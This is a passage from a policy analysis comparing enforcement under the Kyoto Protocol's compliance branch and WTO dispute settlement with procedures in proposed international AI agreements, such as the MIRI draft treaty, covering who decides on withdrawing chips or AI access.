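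This independence has gaps. The 2005 rules do not require members to give up government jobs. The committee noted with regret in the UNFCCC's *Annual report of the Compliance Committee to the Conference of the Parties* (2009) that the UN paid travel costs only for members from developing and transition countries. The others had to find the money elsewhere. Members also lacked legal immunity, and the committee warned in its 2010 annual report that they could face lawsuits over their part in a case.

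The branch tries to reach consensus. If it cannot, a decision needs three-quarters of the members voting, including a majority of those from countries with emission limits and a majority of the rest. If all ten vote and four come from countries with limits, any three members can block a decision, and so can any two of those four, so a country needs more than one ally on the branch to protect it. If each of the ten members were 20% likely to vote against a decision, it would pass about 64% of the time, whereas a decision needing the consent of all five veto-holders in the earlier example would pass 33% of the time.

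### How Greece lost its rights and got them back

Greece had outsourced its emissions accounts to the National Observatory of Athens. The contract expired in early 2007, and the environment ministry did nothing to ensure the work continued, according to Energia.gr's *Greece Forgot About Kyoto for a Full Year*. Officially, the ministry took over the technical work and had given part of it to another contractor by the start of 2008.

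The UN's reviewers examined the Greek accounts during the first handover. According to the UNFCCC's *Annual report of the Compliance Committee to the Conference of the Parties* (2008), they could not tell who was responsible for what or how the old team had passed on its knowledge, and they had no chance to meet the new staff. Greece's accounts for 2005, due in April 2007, arrived seven months late.

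The committee received the reviewers' question on 31 December 2007, and three weeks later all nine branch members present voted to proceed. They invited four experts to advise them, including two from the review team. The experts helped the branch understand the problem, but those two were advising on a complaint they had helped make. Greece took the threat seriously enough to send its deputy environment minister to the hearing in March (Greece, 2008).

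The branch acknowledged the progress Greece reported at the hearing, but still doubted whether the staff were competent, whether they would deliver the accounts on time and whether the system could survive another change of contractor. It made its preliminary finding by consensus on 6 March. Greece submitted a further defence, but the branch held that delivering the next accounts on time would not by itself prove compliance. On 17 April it confirmed the finding by 8 votes to 1. René Lefeber dissented, but the published decision does not include his reasons.

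The branch found that nobody could yet rely on the system that produced Greece's figures. It did not find that Greece had falsified them or missed its emission target. Once the reviewers had identified a problem, Greece had to show that it had fixed it. Such a rule will sometimes penalise a state that has already fixed the problem, which is easier to accept when the penalty is reversible and does little lasting damage.

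Reuters' *Greece suspended from UN Kyoto carbon trading* described the punishment as unprecedented. The suspension also affected companies that had no part in the ministry's failure. Energia.gr's *EC Clashes with Greece on Emissions* reported that more than 150 Greek firms would be unable to trade emissions for three months. The country's ombudsman asked them not to use the ban as an excuse to exceed their emissions limits. But the suspension had no end date, and three months was only the deadline for Greece to submit a repair plan.

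Greece sent its plan in July, and in October the branch rejected it because it had too little detail to assess. By then reviewers had visited Greece again. Their new report, published on 17 October, confirmed that the old contractor had handed over its data and that the new system worked. It also described protections against another gap, such as stand-ins for staff who left and an archive inside the ministry. Greece applied for reinstatement on 27 October with a revised plan, and the branch restored its rights on 13 November, as the UNFCCC's *Decision under paragraph 2 of section X* (2008) records. The suspension had lasted almost seven months, but the branch lifted it only 17 days after Greece applied with the reviewers' evidence.

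### Canada's registry and Croatia's appeal

Canada avoided a suspension by fixing its fault sooner. In April 2008, reviewers reported that it had not set up a working national registry, the electronic system that tracks a country's allowances. Canada blamed procurement delays. Two days before the hearing in June, the UN published an independent technical assessment that found the registry good enough, and the branch dropped the case. The threat of suspension may have helped, but Canada had begun buying the system nine months before the reviewers reported the problem.

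The branch's decision still recorded that Canada had been in breach in April. Canada asked the branch to delete this, arguing that the branch's mandate was to judge only the present. The branch's chair had the secretariat reply that the case was closed, and the committee attached Canada's objection to its annual report.

Croatia's case was harder because it depended on a legal argument. Croatia's allowance was based on its emissions in 1990, when it was still part of Yugoslavia and got much of its electricity from power stations in other Yugoslav republics. To make up for this, UNFCCC members let Croatia add 3.5 million tonnes to its 1990 emissions of 31.7 million in 2006. Croatia then used the higher figure to calculate its Kyoto allowance. Its target was 95% of 1990 emissions for each of five years, so the addition raised the allowance by 3.5 × 0.95 × 5, or about 16.6 million tonnes.

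The reviewers rejected the addition, and on 26 November 2009 the branch agreed with them. It found nothing in the Kyoto rules that let it apply the 2006 decision, which covered only commitments under the parent convention. Croatia replied in the UNFCCC's *Appeal by Croatia against a final decision of the enforcement branch* (2010) that the two treaties belong together, and that Bulgaria, Hungary, Poland, Romania and Slovenia had received similar flexibility without any objection. But those five had chosen a base year other than 1990, while Croatia wanted credit for emissions from power stations abroad. Croatia had a reasonable claim to fair treatment, but the branch said it had no mandate to ensure equal treatment and advised Croatia to raise the matter with the conference of Kyoto's member states.

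A country can appeal to that conference only against a ruling on its emission target, and it must claim within 45 days that the branch denied it due process. Three-quarters of the governments voting must agree to override a decision, and the case then goes back to the branch. The penalty stays in force in the meantime. It was doubtful whether Croatia's case qualified, because the ruling concerned the calculation of its allowance and much of its appeal was about how to interpret treaties.

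Governments discussed the appeal in Cancún in December 2010 but did not finish. According to UNFCCC (2010), they asked the secretariat for a paper on how other international bodies handle claims of denied due process. The delay hurt Croatia, just as deadlock hurt Iran under the snapback.

Croatia had refused to submit a repair plan while its appeal was open. It withdrew the appeal in August 2011 and accepted the reviewers' figures that December. The branch restored Croatia's rights on 8 February 2012, according to the UNFCCC's *Decision under paragraph 2 of section X* (2012). Croatia had gone without them for more than two years over a legal argument that no outside body ever ruled on.

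### The six suspensions

The remaining suspensions were more like Greece's. The Climate Litigation Database's *Non-compliance Procedure of Bulgaria under the Kyoto Protocol* describes substandard accounts and doubts about the institutions and staff behind them. The research institute IISD (2011) reported that reviewers found Ukraine's accounting system did not fully meet the guidelines. Romania and Lithuania lost their trading rights in the same year as Ukraine.

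| Country | Main fault | Suspended | Restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greece | Unreliable accounting system | 17 April 2008 | 13 November 2008 |
| Croatia | Allowance calculated too high | 26 November 2009 | 8 February 2012 |
| Bulgaria | Substandard accounts and accounting system | 28 June 2010 | 4 February 2011 |
| Romania | Accounting system | 2011 | 2012 |
| Ukraine | Accounting system | 2011 | 2012 |
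| Lithuania | Accounting system | 2011 | 2012 |

The UNFCCC also lists cases involving Slovakia, Monaco, Kazakhstan and Liechtenstein, and a second one involving Ukraine. A country on the list did not necessarily lose its trading rights, as Canada's case shows.

### Fixed criteria and nothing to bargain for

The branch had no tariffs to negotiate and no allowances to sell, so it could not gain leverage or lose business by suspending Greece. In the earlier calculation, these two interests pushed a provider's threshold furthest from the neutral one. Members may have shared their governments' sympathies, but a member who wanted a favour from Greece would have needed most of the branch to agree.

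A suspended country could also learn from the published standards how to get its rights back. Greece knew what its accounting system lacked and could end the suspension by fixing it. Iran, by contrast, can regain its sanctions relief only if no permanent member of the Security Council objects. The IAEA's fuel bank uses fixed conditions to decide who may receive uranium, but Kyoto used fixed conditions to withdraw a benefit and to restore it. A recipient of AI benefits would have more reason to correct a fault if it knew doing so would end the penalty.

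The six suspensions suggest that automatic penalties did not make the panel's members reluctant to find a breach, probably because the penalty was mild and reversible. Automatic penalties might make the governments on the IAEA Board reluctant to do so.

In 2008 the committee worried that there were too few expert reviewers and that review teams were applying the standards inconsistently. The shortage had eased by the next year, but two countries facing complaints had raised the issue of consistency, according to the UNFCCC. A panel that applies fixed criteria can still be unfair if the facts it receives depend on which team did the review.

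### Countries that the branch could not reach

All six countries wanted to keep trading, and most of them mainly had to improve their record-keeping. They had sent their own accounts to the UN and let reviewers question them, so the branch did not have to uncover a hidden programme. The branch also never suspended a great power. The United States did not ratify the treaty, and China had no emission limit, which put it outside the branch's authority. Russia had a limit but does not appear on the list of cases. These cases are therefore little evidence of whether the United States or China would accept a penalty from ten individuals.

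The penalty for missing an emission target was harsher on paper. A country would lose 1.3 tonnes from its next allowance for every tonne of excess emissions. It would also lose the right to sell allowances until it showed that it would meet its next target. But a country could avoid the deduction by not accepting another target. Canada, whose emissions were far above its limit, announced its exit from the treaty in December 2011 and left a year later, before the enforcement branch could judge whether it had met its target. Japan and Russia stayed in the treaty but took on no limits for the second period.

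An AI agreement would have the same weakness if it punished a recipient by reducing next year's chip deliveries. A government that had decided to leave, or had found another supplier, would lose little. It would have more reason to stay if it risked losing benefits it was already using, such as cloud computing for its hospitals.

Countries traded through registries connected to an international transaction log, which the UN climate secretariat ran and used to check each transfer. The secretariat could therefore enforce the branch's suspensions without asking every buyer to cooperate. This mattered because the penalties' legal status was uncertain. Kyoto required a treaty amendment to make them binding, but the members adopted the rules by an ordinary decision and agreed to consider an amendment later.

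An independent verifier for AI would have no comparable control over supply, because the provider would still be running the models.

### Missing chips and secret training runs

An AI agreement would probably include several duties that resemble Kyoto's accounting rules. A recipient might have to declare how many advanced chips it has and where they are, report large training runs by a set date, and let inspectors into its data centres. A panel could settle most disputes about these duties from documents and visits, and automatic penalties would suit such duties.

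Suppose a recipient declares 10,000 chips and inspectors find only 9,600. The panel could suspend new deliveries until the recipient accounted for the other 400, without having to prove what had happened to them, much as the branch suspended Greece's trading rights without proving its emission figures wrong. The panel could also suspend deliveries if the recipient refused to admit inspectors, although the agreement would need an exception for sites that were unsafe to visit.

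Disputes like Croatia's are also likely. A state might train a model on chips it rents in another country and argue that the computing counts towards that country's ceiling. Governments should settle as many of these questions as they can in the treaty itself. Otherwise, a panel bound by the text may reach a result that many members consider unfair, and an appeal to a conference of governments could take years.

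A secret training run would be much harder for such a panel to judge. The government would deny it, and the chips might not appear in any register. The evidence might consist of unusual electricity use and an informant's account, and no fixed criterion can determine how much to trust an informant. Making the accused state prove its innocence, as the branch in effect did with Greece, would be dangerous because a rival could raise a suspicion that the state had no way to dispel. Greece could show inspectors a working accounting system, but no state can easily prove that it has no hidden data centre.

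Accounting rules would still make some secret runs harder. A government that moved declared chips to a hidden site would have to explain the gap in its records or falsify them, and the panel could act on the gap within weeks. The rules would not catch a government that had never declared any of the chips at its hidden site. To withdraw benefits in that case, the panel would need a higher standard of proof than the branch applied to Greece, and the members would have to agree on that standard before anyone made an accusation.

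## Trade disputes: a ruling before benefits are withdrawn

Croatia never obtained an outside ruling on its dispute with Kyoto's panel. Under the fuller procedure of the World Trade Organization (WTO), a member that accuses another of breaking the rules must win a case before it may withdraw any of the benefits that members owe one another, such as low tariffs and market access. The procedure operated in full from 1995 until December 2019, when its appeal body no longer had enough judges to hear new appeals.

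### Who takes each step

Under Article 23, the central provision of the WTO's *Understanding on Rules and Procedures Governing the Settlement of Disputes*, members must "not make a determination" that another member has committed a violation except through the WTO's procedure. They must also use that procedure to settle how much time the other member gets to comply and how large the penalty may be. WTO members thus gave up the freedom to take countermeasures based on their own assessment in disputes about trade rules.

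A panel, normally of three trade experts, establishes the facts and decides whether there was a breach. The panellists serve as individuals, and governments may not instruct them. If the loser appeals, three members of a standing Appellate Body review the panel's legal reasoning. The Dispute Settlement Body, in which every member government has a seat, then adopts the ruling. If the loser does not comply, the winner may ask to suspend some of the benefits it owes the loser, usually by raising tariffs. Arbitrators settle any disagreement about the amount suspended, which must match the harm.

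The rules also limit retaliation in areas unrelated to the dispute. The winning government should first retaliate in the sector where the violation occurred. It may turn to another sector, or to a different trade agreement, only if that is impractical or ineffective, and it has to give its reasons. But all goods count as one sector, so a government that wins a case about fruit can raise tariffs on handbags.

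The table compares the time limits with the dates of a dispute between the United States and the European Union over bananas.

| Step | Time the rules allow | Bananas case |
|---|---|---|
| Consultations | 60 days, or 20 if urgent | Requested 5 February 1996 |
| Panel | Nine months from its creation to the adoption of its report, or 12 with an appeal | Created 8 May 1996, reported 22 May 1997 |
| Appeal | 60 days, at most 90 | 11 June to 9 September 1997 |
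| Adoption | 30 days after an appeal report | 25 September 1997 |
| Time to comply | Normally up to 15 months | Until 1 January 1999 |
| Arbitration on the amount | 60 days | Decision circulated 9 April 1999 |
| Authorised retaliation | On request after the arbitration | 19 April 1999 |

Even if everyone keeps to these time limits, a losing party that appeals and uses all the time it is allowed can delay retaliation for about two and a half years.

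### How the loser lost its veto

Before 1995, the losing side could stop a ruling from taking effect. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the treaty on which the WTO builds, governments adopted rulings by a consensus that had to include the loser. The EU blocked two rulings against its banana rules this way, in 1993 and 1994.

The 1995 reform kept the consensus rule but reversed its effect. The Dispute Settlement Body now creates a panel, adopts a ruling or authorises retaliation unless every member present agrees not to. The loser therefore can't block a ruling unless the winner also agrees to reject it. An accused member can still object to the first request for a panel, but when the EU did so in the bananas case, it gained only two weeks.

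This is the reverse veto from Iran's case, but a panel filters out weak accusations first. After a ruling that follows a year of evidence and argument, the probability of a violation should be well above 30%. In the earlier illustration, a reversed vote became the safer rule at that point.

### Three years over bananas

The EU let in bananas from former colonies in Africa, the Caribbean and the Pacific on better terms than Latin American fruit, much of which American companies sold. Ecuador, Guatemala, Honduras, Mexico and the United States complained. The US Trade Representative's chronology, *Regime for the Importation, Sale and Distribution of Bananas*, records that the panel found the EU in breach and that the Appellate Body mostly agreed. An arbitrator gave the EU 15 months and a week to comply.

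The EU adopted new rules, but a panel found that these were not fully compatible with its obligations either. The United States asked to retaliate against $520 million of trade, and the arbitrators allowed $191.4 million. Ecuador later asked for $450 million and got $201.6 million. Both countries claimed more than twice what the arbitrators allowed, so a provider that sets its own penalty may well set it too high, even when it is right about the breach.

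The United States was authorised to retaliate three years and two months after it made its complaint. If a case of that length had begun when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, it would have ended in February 2026, two months before Anthropic gave selected companies an early version of Mythos. If the 70 units of damage from a missed violation in the earlier illustration built up evenly over four years, about 56 of them would occur before the penalty began.

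Much of that delay came from giving the EU time to change its law. A government can stop a training run within a day, so an AI agreement could leave that stage out. If it combined the WTO's 20 days for urgent consultations with the 90 days WTO rules give a panel to check compliance, it could have a ruling in under four months, by which time about 5 of the 70 units of damage would have occurred. That may be optimistic, because the panel took more than a year to report when Ecuador challenged the EU's banana rules again in 2007. An AI panel might also have to look for a hidden data centre.

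The penalty also did not make up for the delay. If American losses had been $191.4 million a year since the complaint, they would have passed $600 million before retaliation began, and WTO rules did not require the EU to repay any of it.

Retaliation brought the EU to a compromise. In April 2001 it promised the United States and Ecuador a new import system, and the United States agreed to lift its extra duties in stages. But WTO panels again found the EU in breach in 2008, and the parties did not formally close the case until 2012, although Read's *The Anatomy of the EU-US WTO Banana Trade Dispute* describes the dispute as "finally resolved in July 2001".

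A country that imports little from a large opponent cannot hurt it much with tariffs, so the arbitrators also let Ecuador suspend its protection of European copyrights, industrial designs and regional product names. Ecuador never used this right, but gave it up only as part of the 2001 deal. A small state that lost promised AI access could ask for a similar right against the provider's software companies.

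### Acting before the ruling

The United States retaliated before it had permission. The arbitrators were due to report on 2 March 1999 but asked for more information instead. On 4 March, the US Customs Service demanded larger financial guarantees from importers of a list of European goods, backdated to 3 March.

The EU brought a separate case about this and won. In WTO's *United States* (2000), the Appellate Body left in place the finding that the United States had suspended benefits without authorisation. It reversed another finding, that the United States had made a forbidden determination, only because the EU had not argued that point. By then the United States had replaced the guarantees with authorised duties, so the judges recommended nothing, and the United States faced no penalty for acting 47 days early. To deter early cut-offs, an AI agreement would need to make the provider pay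 for the days of lost service, even if the recipient later turned out to be guilty.

Section 301 of the US Trade Act of 1974 still encourages such action by letting the US government decide for itself that another country's trade policy is unfair. Japan's trade ministry, METI, argues that such unilateral measures contradict Article 23, and says the United States has often threatened to use them to make other countries change their laws. In 1999 a WTO panel let Section 301 stand because the US government had promised to use it in line with WTO rulings.

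In 2026 the United States used the law against Brazil, imposing an extra duty of 25% on most Brazilian goods and another of 12.5% over allegations of forced labour. Brazil asked for a dispute panel on 24 November, as the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026) reports. The United States objected to this first request, saying that its investigations had addressed Brazilian policies that harm the United States.

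That answer points to a gap in Article 23, which applies only when a member seeks redress under the WTO agreements, so a government can avoid it by saying that it is punishing something else. Brazil can also rely on the United States' promise not to raise tariffs above agreed levels. An AI agreement would need a similar promise to keep supplying until there is a ruling. If it only banned providers from judging compliance by themselves, a provider could still cut off a recipient by giving a reason unrelated to compliance.

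### Extra benefits on equal terms

A provider can also punish one recipient for conduct that it overlooks in another, even when the accusation is true. The closest WTO ruling concerns voluntary benefits. Rich countries are allowed to charge developing countries lower tariffs than they charge everyone else. The EU gave 12 countries a further reduction to help them fight the drug trade. One was Pakistan, whose textiles compete with India's, and India complained.

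The panel took the strict view that the EU had to give nearly all developing countries the same preferences. In the WTO's *European Communities* (2004), the Appellate Body allowed more variation. USTR's *Conditions for the Granting of Tariff Preferences to Developing Countries* records that a provider of preferences may treat recipients differently if it offers identical treatment to all that are "similarly-situated". In this case that meant all countries with the same development, financial and trade needs that the preferences address. The EU still lost because its list was closed, with no objective criteria that would let another country with a similar drug problem join. The Dispute Settlement Body adopted the ruling on 20 April 2004.

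The EU then opened its extra preferences to any vulnerable developing country that ratified and carried out a list of treaties on human rights, labour, the environment and good government. In 2010 it withdrew them from Sri Lanka for failing to carry out three human rights treaties, and it restored them in 2017. The European Commission ran the investigation, although it relied partly on reports by UN experts. The open criteria let Sri Lanka qualify again, but the EU, as the provider, still decided whether it had met them.

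For AI benefits, such a rule would make favouritism easier to prove. Suppose a provider stops chip deliveries to one recipient because inspectors cannot find 4% of its declared chips, but continues deliveries to an ally with 6% missing. The first recipient could compare the two inspection reports and leave the provider to explain the difference, without having to prove that the real motive was anger over a tariff or a UN vote. Likewise, the five countries that the US chip rule of November 2026 singles out for resale risk could ask which measure of risk put them on the list and which other countries exceeded it.

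A provider could still choose a criterion that fits only the state it wants to punish. The Appellate Body tried to limit this by requiring an objective standard for the need behind a preference, and suggested that a need widely recognised in international agreements would meet that standard. An AI agreement could go further and set the criteria in the treaty itself. Comparing recipients also requires equally good inspections everywhere, since a recipient that hides its records may look better than one that opens them. Equal treatment does not guarantee supply, because a provider with no other duty could comply by cutting off everyone.

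### An appeal body without judges

The 1995 reform left one ordinary veto in place, over appointments to the Appellate Body. The Dispute Settlement Body fills the Appellate Body's seven seats by consensus, for four-year terms. The United States refused to approve new members. According to the European Parliament's *The European Union and the World Trade Organization*, the Appellate Body has been unable to work since December 2019 because its members' terms ended and they were not replaced.

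This brought back the loser's veto in another form. Once a party appeals, the other members cannot adopt the panel's report until the appeal is over, and the appeal cannot finish because the Appellate Body has no members. Trade lawyers call this appealing into the void. In September 2020 a panel ruled against American tariffs on Chinese goods under Section 301, and the United States appealed the next month. If Brazil wins its new case, the United States can do the same. Brazil would then have a favourable ruling but no authorisation to retaliate, and Article 23 forbids retaliation without it.

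On 24 November 2026 Colombia, speaking for 132 members, proposed for the 102nd time to fill the vacancies on the Appellate Body, and the United States refused again. It argues that the Appellate Body created rights and obligations that members had never agreed to, and it has listed 56 examples from 2000 to 2019. The complaint has some merit. The dispute rules say that rulings cannot add to members' obligations, but members can reject a ruling only if the winner agrees, and adopting a binding interpretation of a WTO agreement takes a three-quarters vote, which is hard to obtain. A large member that thought the judges had gone too far therefore had few ways to correct them other than blocking appointments. But the US refusal has stopped appeals for all members, including those that accept the judges' reading of the rules.

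The panels still work because nobody can veto their membership. If the parties cannot agree on panellists within 20 days, either can ask the WTO's Director-General to appoint them. The designers of an AI agreement could have every judge appointed this way, or let judges stay in office until their successors are appointed.

Many WTO members have set up a substitute for the Appellate Body, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement, which took effect in April 2020. It uses a clause in the WTO's dispute rules that lets the parties to a case choose arbitration. Participants promise to send appeals to arbitrators drawn at random from a pool of ten. The first appeal award came in December 2022, in a dispute over Colombian duties on frozen fries from the EU. *The WTO's Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA)* (Pauwelyn, 2023) describes the arrangement's procedure and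 several of its innovations.

Cambodia's arrival brought the arrangement to 62 participants, counting the EU and each of its member states, and its coverage to 60.4% of world trade, according to The Brussels Times' *EU welcomes Cambodia to WTO arbitration scheme* (2026). Global Affairs Canada's *Joint statement by WTO Members participating in the MPIA* (2026) lists China, Japan and the United Kingdom as participants, but not the United States. China, one of the two most likely providers of AI benefits, has thus accepted binding appeals in trade disputes with the other participants. The United States can still block a ruling in a dispute with any WTO member by appealing to the organization's non-functioning Appellate Body.

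The EU has also given itself the power to retaliate when an opponent does this. In a study for the European Parliament, Stoll, Hagemejer and colleagues (2026) recommend using such tools credibly. A winner that acts on a panel's ruling is in a much better position than an accuser with no ruling, but it again decides on its own when to withdraw benefits.

WTO members have been discussing reform since 2022, as Trade β Blog's *TIMELINE* (2026) records. At a session in October 2026 they considered making panel reports final. This would end appeals "into the void" and shorten disputes, but a panel's legal mistakes would stand. For urgent AI cases, a single ruling with no appeal may be better if the penalty is short and reversible.

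### Security claims that states want to judge alone

GATT's Article XXI lets a member take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests if the action relates to nuclear materials or to arms and military supplies, or if the member takes it during a war or another emergency in international relations. The United States has long argued that the quoted words make each member the only judge of its own security, but WTO panels have disagreed.

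The first ruling, in April 2019, concerned Russian limits on Ukrainian goods crossing Russia by road and rail. The panel held that it could check for itself whether there was an emergency. A member may define its own security interests but must do so in good faith, and its measures must be plausibly connected to those interests. Russia passed this test because its conflict with Ukraine was plainly an emergency.

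Even this mild test can rule out a security claim that covers something unrelated to security. In 2020 another panel applied it to Saudi Arabia, which had broken off relations with Qatar. The panel found that Saudi Arabia could justify measures that kept a Qatari broadcaster from hiring Saudi lawyers, but not its failure to prosecute a pirate channel that was showing the broadcaster's football matches, because that failure had no plausible link to its security.

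In December 2022, WTO panels ruled against the tariffs that the United States had put on steel and aluminium in 2018 in the name of national security. They found that the tariffs were not a response to war or a comparable emergency. The US Trade Representative's office replied that it would not cede decisions about essential security to WTO panels and did not intend to remove the duties. In January 2023 the United States appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which had no members and could not hear the case.

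The wording gives the American position reasonable support. It is also hard to imagine a government obeying three trade experts who tell it to restore supplies that it believes an enemy will use against it. But if no one can review a security claim, a provider can escape every other rule in the agreement by making one.

This problem would arise immediately with AI benefits. When China complained to the WTO in December 2022 about American export controls on advanced chips, the United States replied that the matter concerned national security and was not suitable for the WTO's dispute procedure. Officials also cited national security when they cut off Anthropic's models in June 2026. Under the panels' test, controls on chips for a foreign army would be fairly easy to defend, because the article mentions military supplies. The June order would be harder to defend, because a reported jailbreak,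 though dangerous, is not obviously an emergency between the United States and the United Kingdom, whose hospitals also lost access.

A treaty could provide compensation for lost benefits without requiring judges to rule on the danger. The United States has itself suggested that a member harmed by a security measure could claim for the benefits it lost without challenging the measure. Under an AI agreement with such a rule, a provider could stop deliveries on security grounds without disclosing its intelligence, but it would owe the recipient compensation set by arbitrators. A provider facing a serious threat would probably pay, while one seeking a concession on digital taxes would have to decide whether the pressure justified the expense.

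## Who would decide under proposed AI agreements

Four of the most detailed proposals for AI agreements appeared between 2023 and 2025. None requires a state to win an outside ruling before it withdraws benefits, as a WTO member must. The proposals focus mainly on limits on AI and how to verify them, and they leave much of the procedure for punishing a breach to later negotiators.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a complete draft treaty written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants governments to halt the most advanced AI development. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an organisation that would certify countries whose AI regulation meets minimum standards. *Domestic frontier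 AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) suggests selling advanced chips only to countries that follow an international agency's safety rules. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) focuses on inspection methods but includes a short guide to acting on doubtful evidence.

| Proposal | Who establishes the facts | Who makes the determination | Who withdraws what | Time limits |
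|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | A technical body, plus US and Chinese inspectors and intelligence agencies | An Executive Council, at first the US and China, by consensus | The Council can make a state give up AI hardware and call for sanctions; states can also act alone | 36 hours and 5 days for the accused to reply; none for the ruling |
| Trager and colleagues | The certifying organisation | The same organisation; voting rule not specified | Member states restrict trade in AI products, chips and other inputs | Not specified |
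| Belfield | An international AI agency | Unclear: the agency monitors, but participating states reassess | Participating states refuse to export advanced chips | Not specified |
| Baker and colleagues | A verifier | Not specified | The verifier can demand a pause; unnamed "enforcing parties" impose penalties | Not specified |

### The MIRI draft and its two bodies

The MIRI draft bans training runs above 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps used to measure a run's size. Some developers were already slightly above that level in 2025. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval, while anyone may carry out smaller ones. Members must keep every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 in 2025) in declared data centres that inspectors can monitor.

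Members can own and buy AI chips in return. The draft presumes that chip sales between members will be approved and sales to outsiders refused. Scher and colleagues see this as a reason to join. Outsiders could still rent monitored chips over the internet, although members could ban that too. The rules for chipmaking machines are stricter because a state might join, build up its own chip industry and then leave. The Executive Council must consent to each sale.

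The Council starts with two members, the United States and China. It appoints the Director-General of the technical body for a four-year term, renewable once, and sets the budget. Because the Council acts only by consensus, both governments would have to agree to recall the Director-General, but either could block a second term.

The technical body registers chips, approves their transfer and can halt a training run that shows worrying capabilities. If it cannot verify how a data centre is using its chips, the operator must switch them off, even if nobody has proved a breach. When delay would be dangerous, the Director-General can change the training limits immediately, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it.

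A medium-sized training run also needs written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, both present at the data centre. They check that the developer uses only techniques on an approved list. Either inspector may refuse or demand changes, and the draft doesn't limit their grounds for refusing or set a deadline for their decision.

### What the United States and China could each block

Both leading powers would hold vetoes under this draft. Every Council decision to act needs the consent of all members, and each member can overrule the technical body. At the start, either government could block:

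- a medium-sized training run in any member country;
- an inspection of a suspected secret site, which the draft calls a challenge inspection;
- a finding that a member has broken the agreement, and any penalty for it;
- a sale of chips or chipmaking machines from one member to another;
- an amendment, or a new seat on the Council.

Under the draft, a Council member accused of a violation can still take part in the decision on whether to inspect it. If satellite pictures suggested a secret data centre in Nevada, the United States could refuse the inspection. The draft takes its challenge inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention but requires the Council to approve them. Under the convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's Executive Council vote against it within 12 hours, and neither the accuser nor the accused can vote.

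Vetoes protect a recipient when they can block a penalty, but harm it when they can block a permission it needs. If each veto-holder independently has a 20% chance of objecting, as in the earlier illustration, a penalty is approved 64% of the time with two veto-holders and 33% of the time with five. At the same 20% chance, an honest developer that needs approval from both inspectors would also get it only 64% of the time.

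Scher and colleagues have practical reasons for this design. No agreement would work without the United States and China, and a small Council can change the rules quickly. Requiring consensus also stops either power from using the Council against the other's friends. The drafters leave the Council's membership to negotiators and expect that other states with influence over AI may join. If the consensus rule stayed, each new member would also have a veto.

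### A member that did nothing wrong

A member outside the Council might use 2,000 declared chips for weather forecasting, and the United States might wrongly conclude from the chips' electricity use that someone is training a banned model on them.

Under the draft's dispute procedure, the accused state must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The technical body monitors the state's chips and can rerun some of its jobs to check what they were, so the state may have good evidence for its explanation. But in a dispute, the technical body can only compile evidence and recommend a solution to the Council. The drafters hoped that short deadlines would persuade states to wait for a ruling before acting, but they set no deadline for the ruling.

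If China is unconvinced by the accusation, the Council cannot punish the accused state. It cannot clear the state either, because that would need American consent.

The United States could meanwhile withdraw benefits without a ruling, because the draft presumes that the technical body will approve chip sales between members but does not oblige anyone to sell. The United States could also overrule the technical body's approval of a Chinese sale, so the draft, read literally, lets it stop China's deliveries as well as its own.

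The draft lets any member take "Protective Actions" against a state when there is credible evidence that it is working towards superintelligence. These include cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes on AI hardware. They must be necessary and proportionate, and outside emergencies members should first try measures such as sanctions. The acting state must publish its reasons and the conditions under which it will stop, but it judges the evidence itself. Under another clause, members must assume that anyone who exceeds the training limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence, so a mistaken estimate of a training run's size might be enough to justify an attack.

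The Council reviews each Protective Action afterwards, but a Council member that carried one out could veto any criticism. The other members promise not to retaliate against actions that follow the rules. The draft forbids using Protective Actions as a pretext for seizing territory or resources, which offers some protection against pressure over unrelated disputes. It has no similar rule for chip sales or sanctions.

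A state that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, hand over its large clusters to the Council's control or have them permanently disabled. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, prefers four months' notice, roughly the fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre, so that members could respond if an outsider caught up with them. This would let an accused state leave sooner, whether or not it was guilty. Finke also warns that violations are more likely if an agreement leaves states too little sovereignty.

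The accused state's best protection is therefore Chinese support, and a state that had quarrelled with both powers would lack it. With only two members on the Council, barring accusers from voting would leave the decision to the accuser's main rival, so the rule could work only if the Council had more members or an outside panel. A simpler improvement would be to let an accused state demand an inspection of itself, with the technical body required to publish the result.

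### Certified countries and approved chip buyers

Under Trager and colleagues' proposal, an International AI Organization would examine whether each country has adopted the agreed standards and can enforce them, even if no one has accused it of a violation. The organisation might, for example, require countries to license training runs above 10^24 FLOP and data centres with more than 1,000 advanced chips. A country that could not afford a regulator could ask the organisation to monitor its companies.

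Member states would cut off an uncertified country's access to AI chips and other inputs and refuse imports of goods that contain its AI. They would impose these restrictions through their own laws, not through the organisation. Trager and colleagues suggest making such laws a condition of certification. A government that wanted to spare an ally would then have to risk its own certification or persuade the others to change the rules. The restrictions would apply unless enough governments agreed to stop them, which resembles a reverse veto.

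A certification system does not have to treat every secret training run as a breach by the state. If a company exceeds the limit and its regulator promptly punishes it, the country has shown that its system works. Routine reviews also give a rival fewer chances to time an accusation to a tariff dispute. But decertification would hurt every AI company in the country, including those that had followed the rules.

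The organisation's board could favour some countries over others. Trager and colleagues want it to include countries with leading AI industries, countries without them, technical experts and civil society. It might reserve seats for the most advanced AI states, as the IAEA's Board does for nuclear technology. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the great powers disagree more about AI than they did about nuclear weapons or aviation, and that rivals might try to use inspections to learn about each other's leading companies. They therefore leave open whether the organisation should belong to the United Nations, and consider a non-profit or a public-private partnership instead. They want procedures that keep the organisation from serving political ends outside its mandate, but do not propose a voting rule or a way to appeal decisions.

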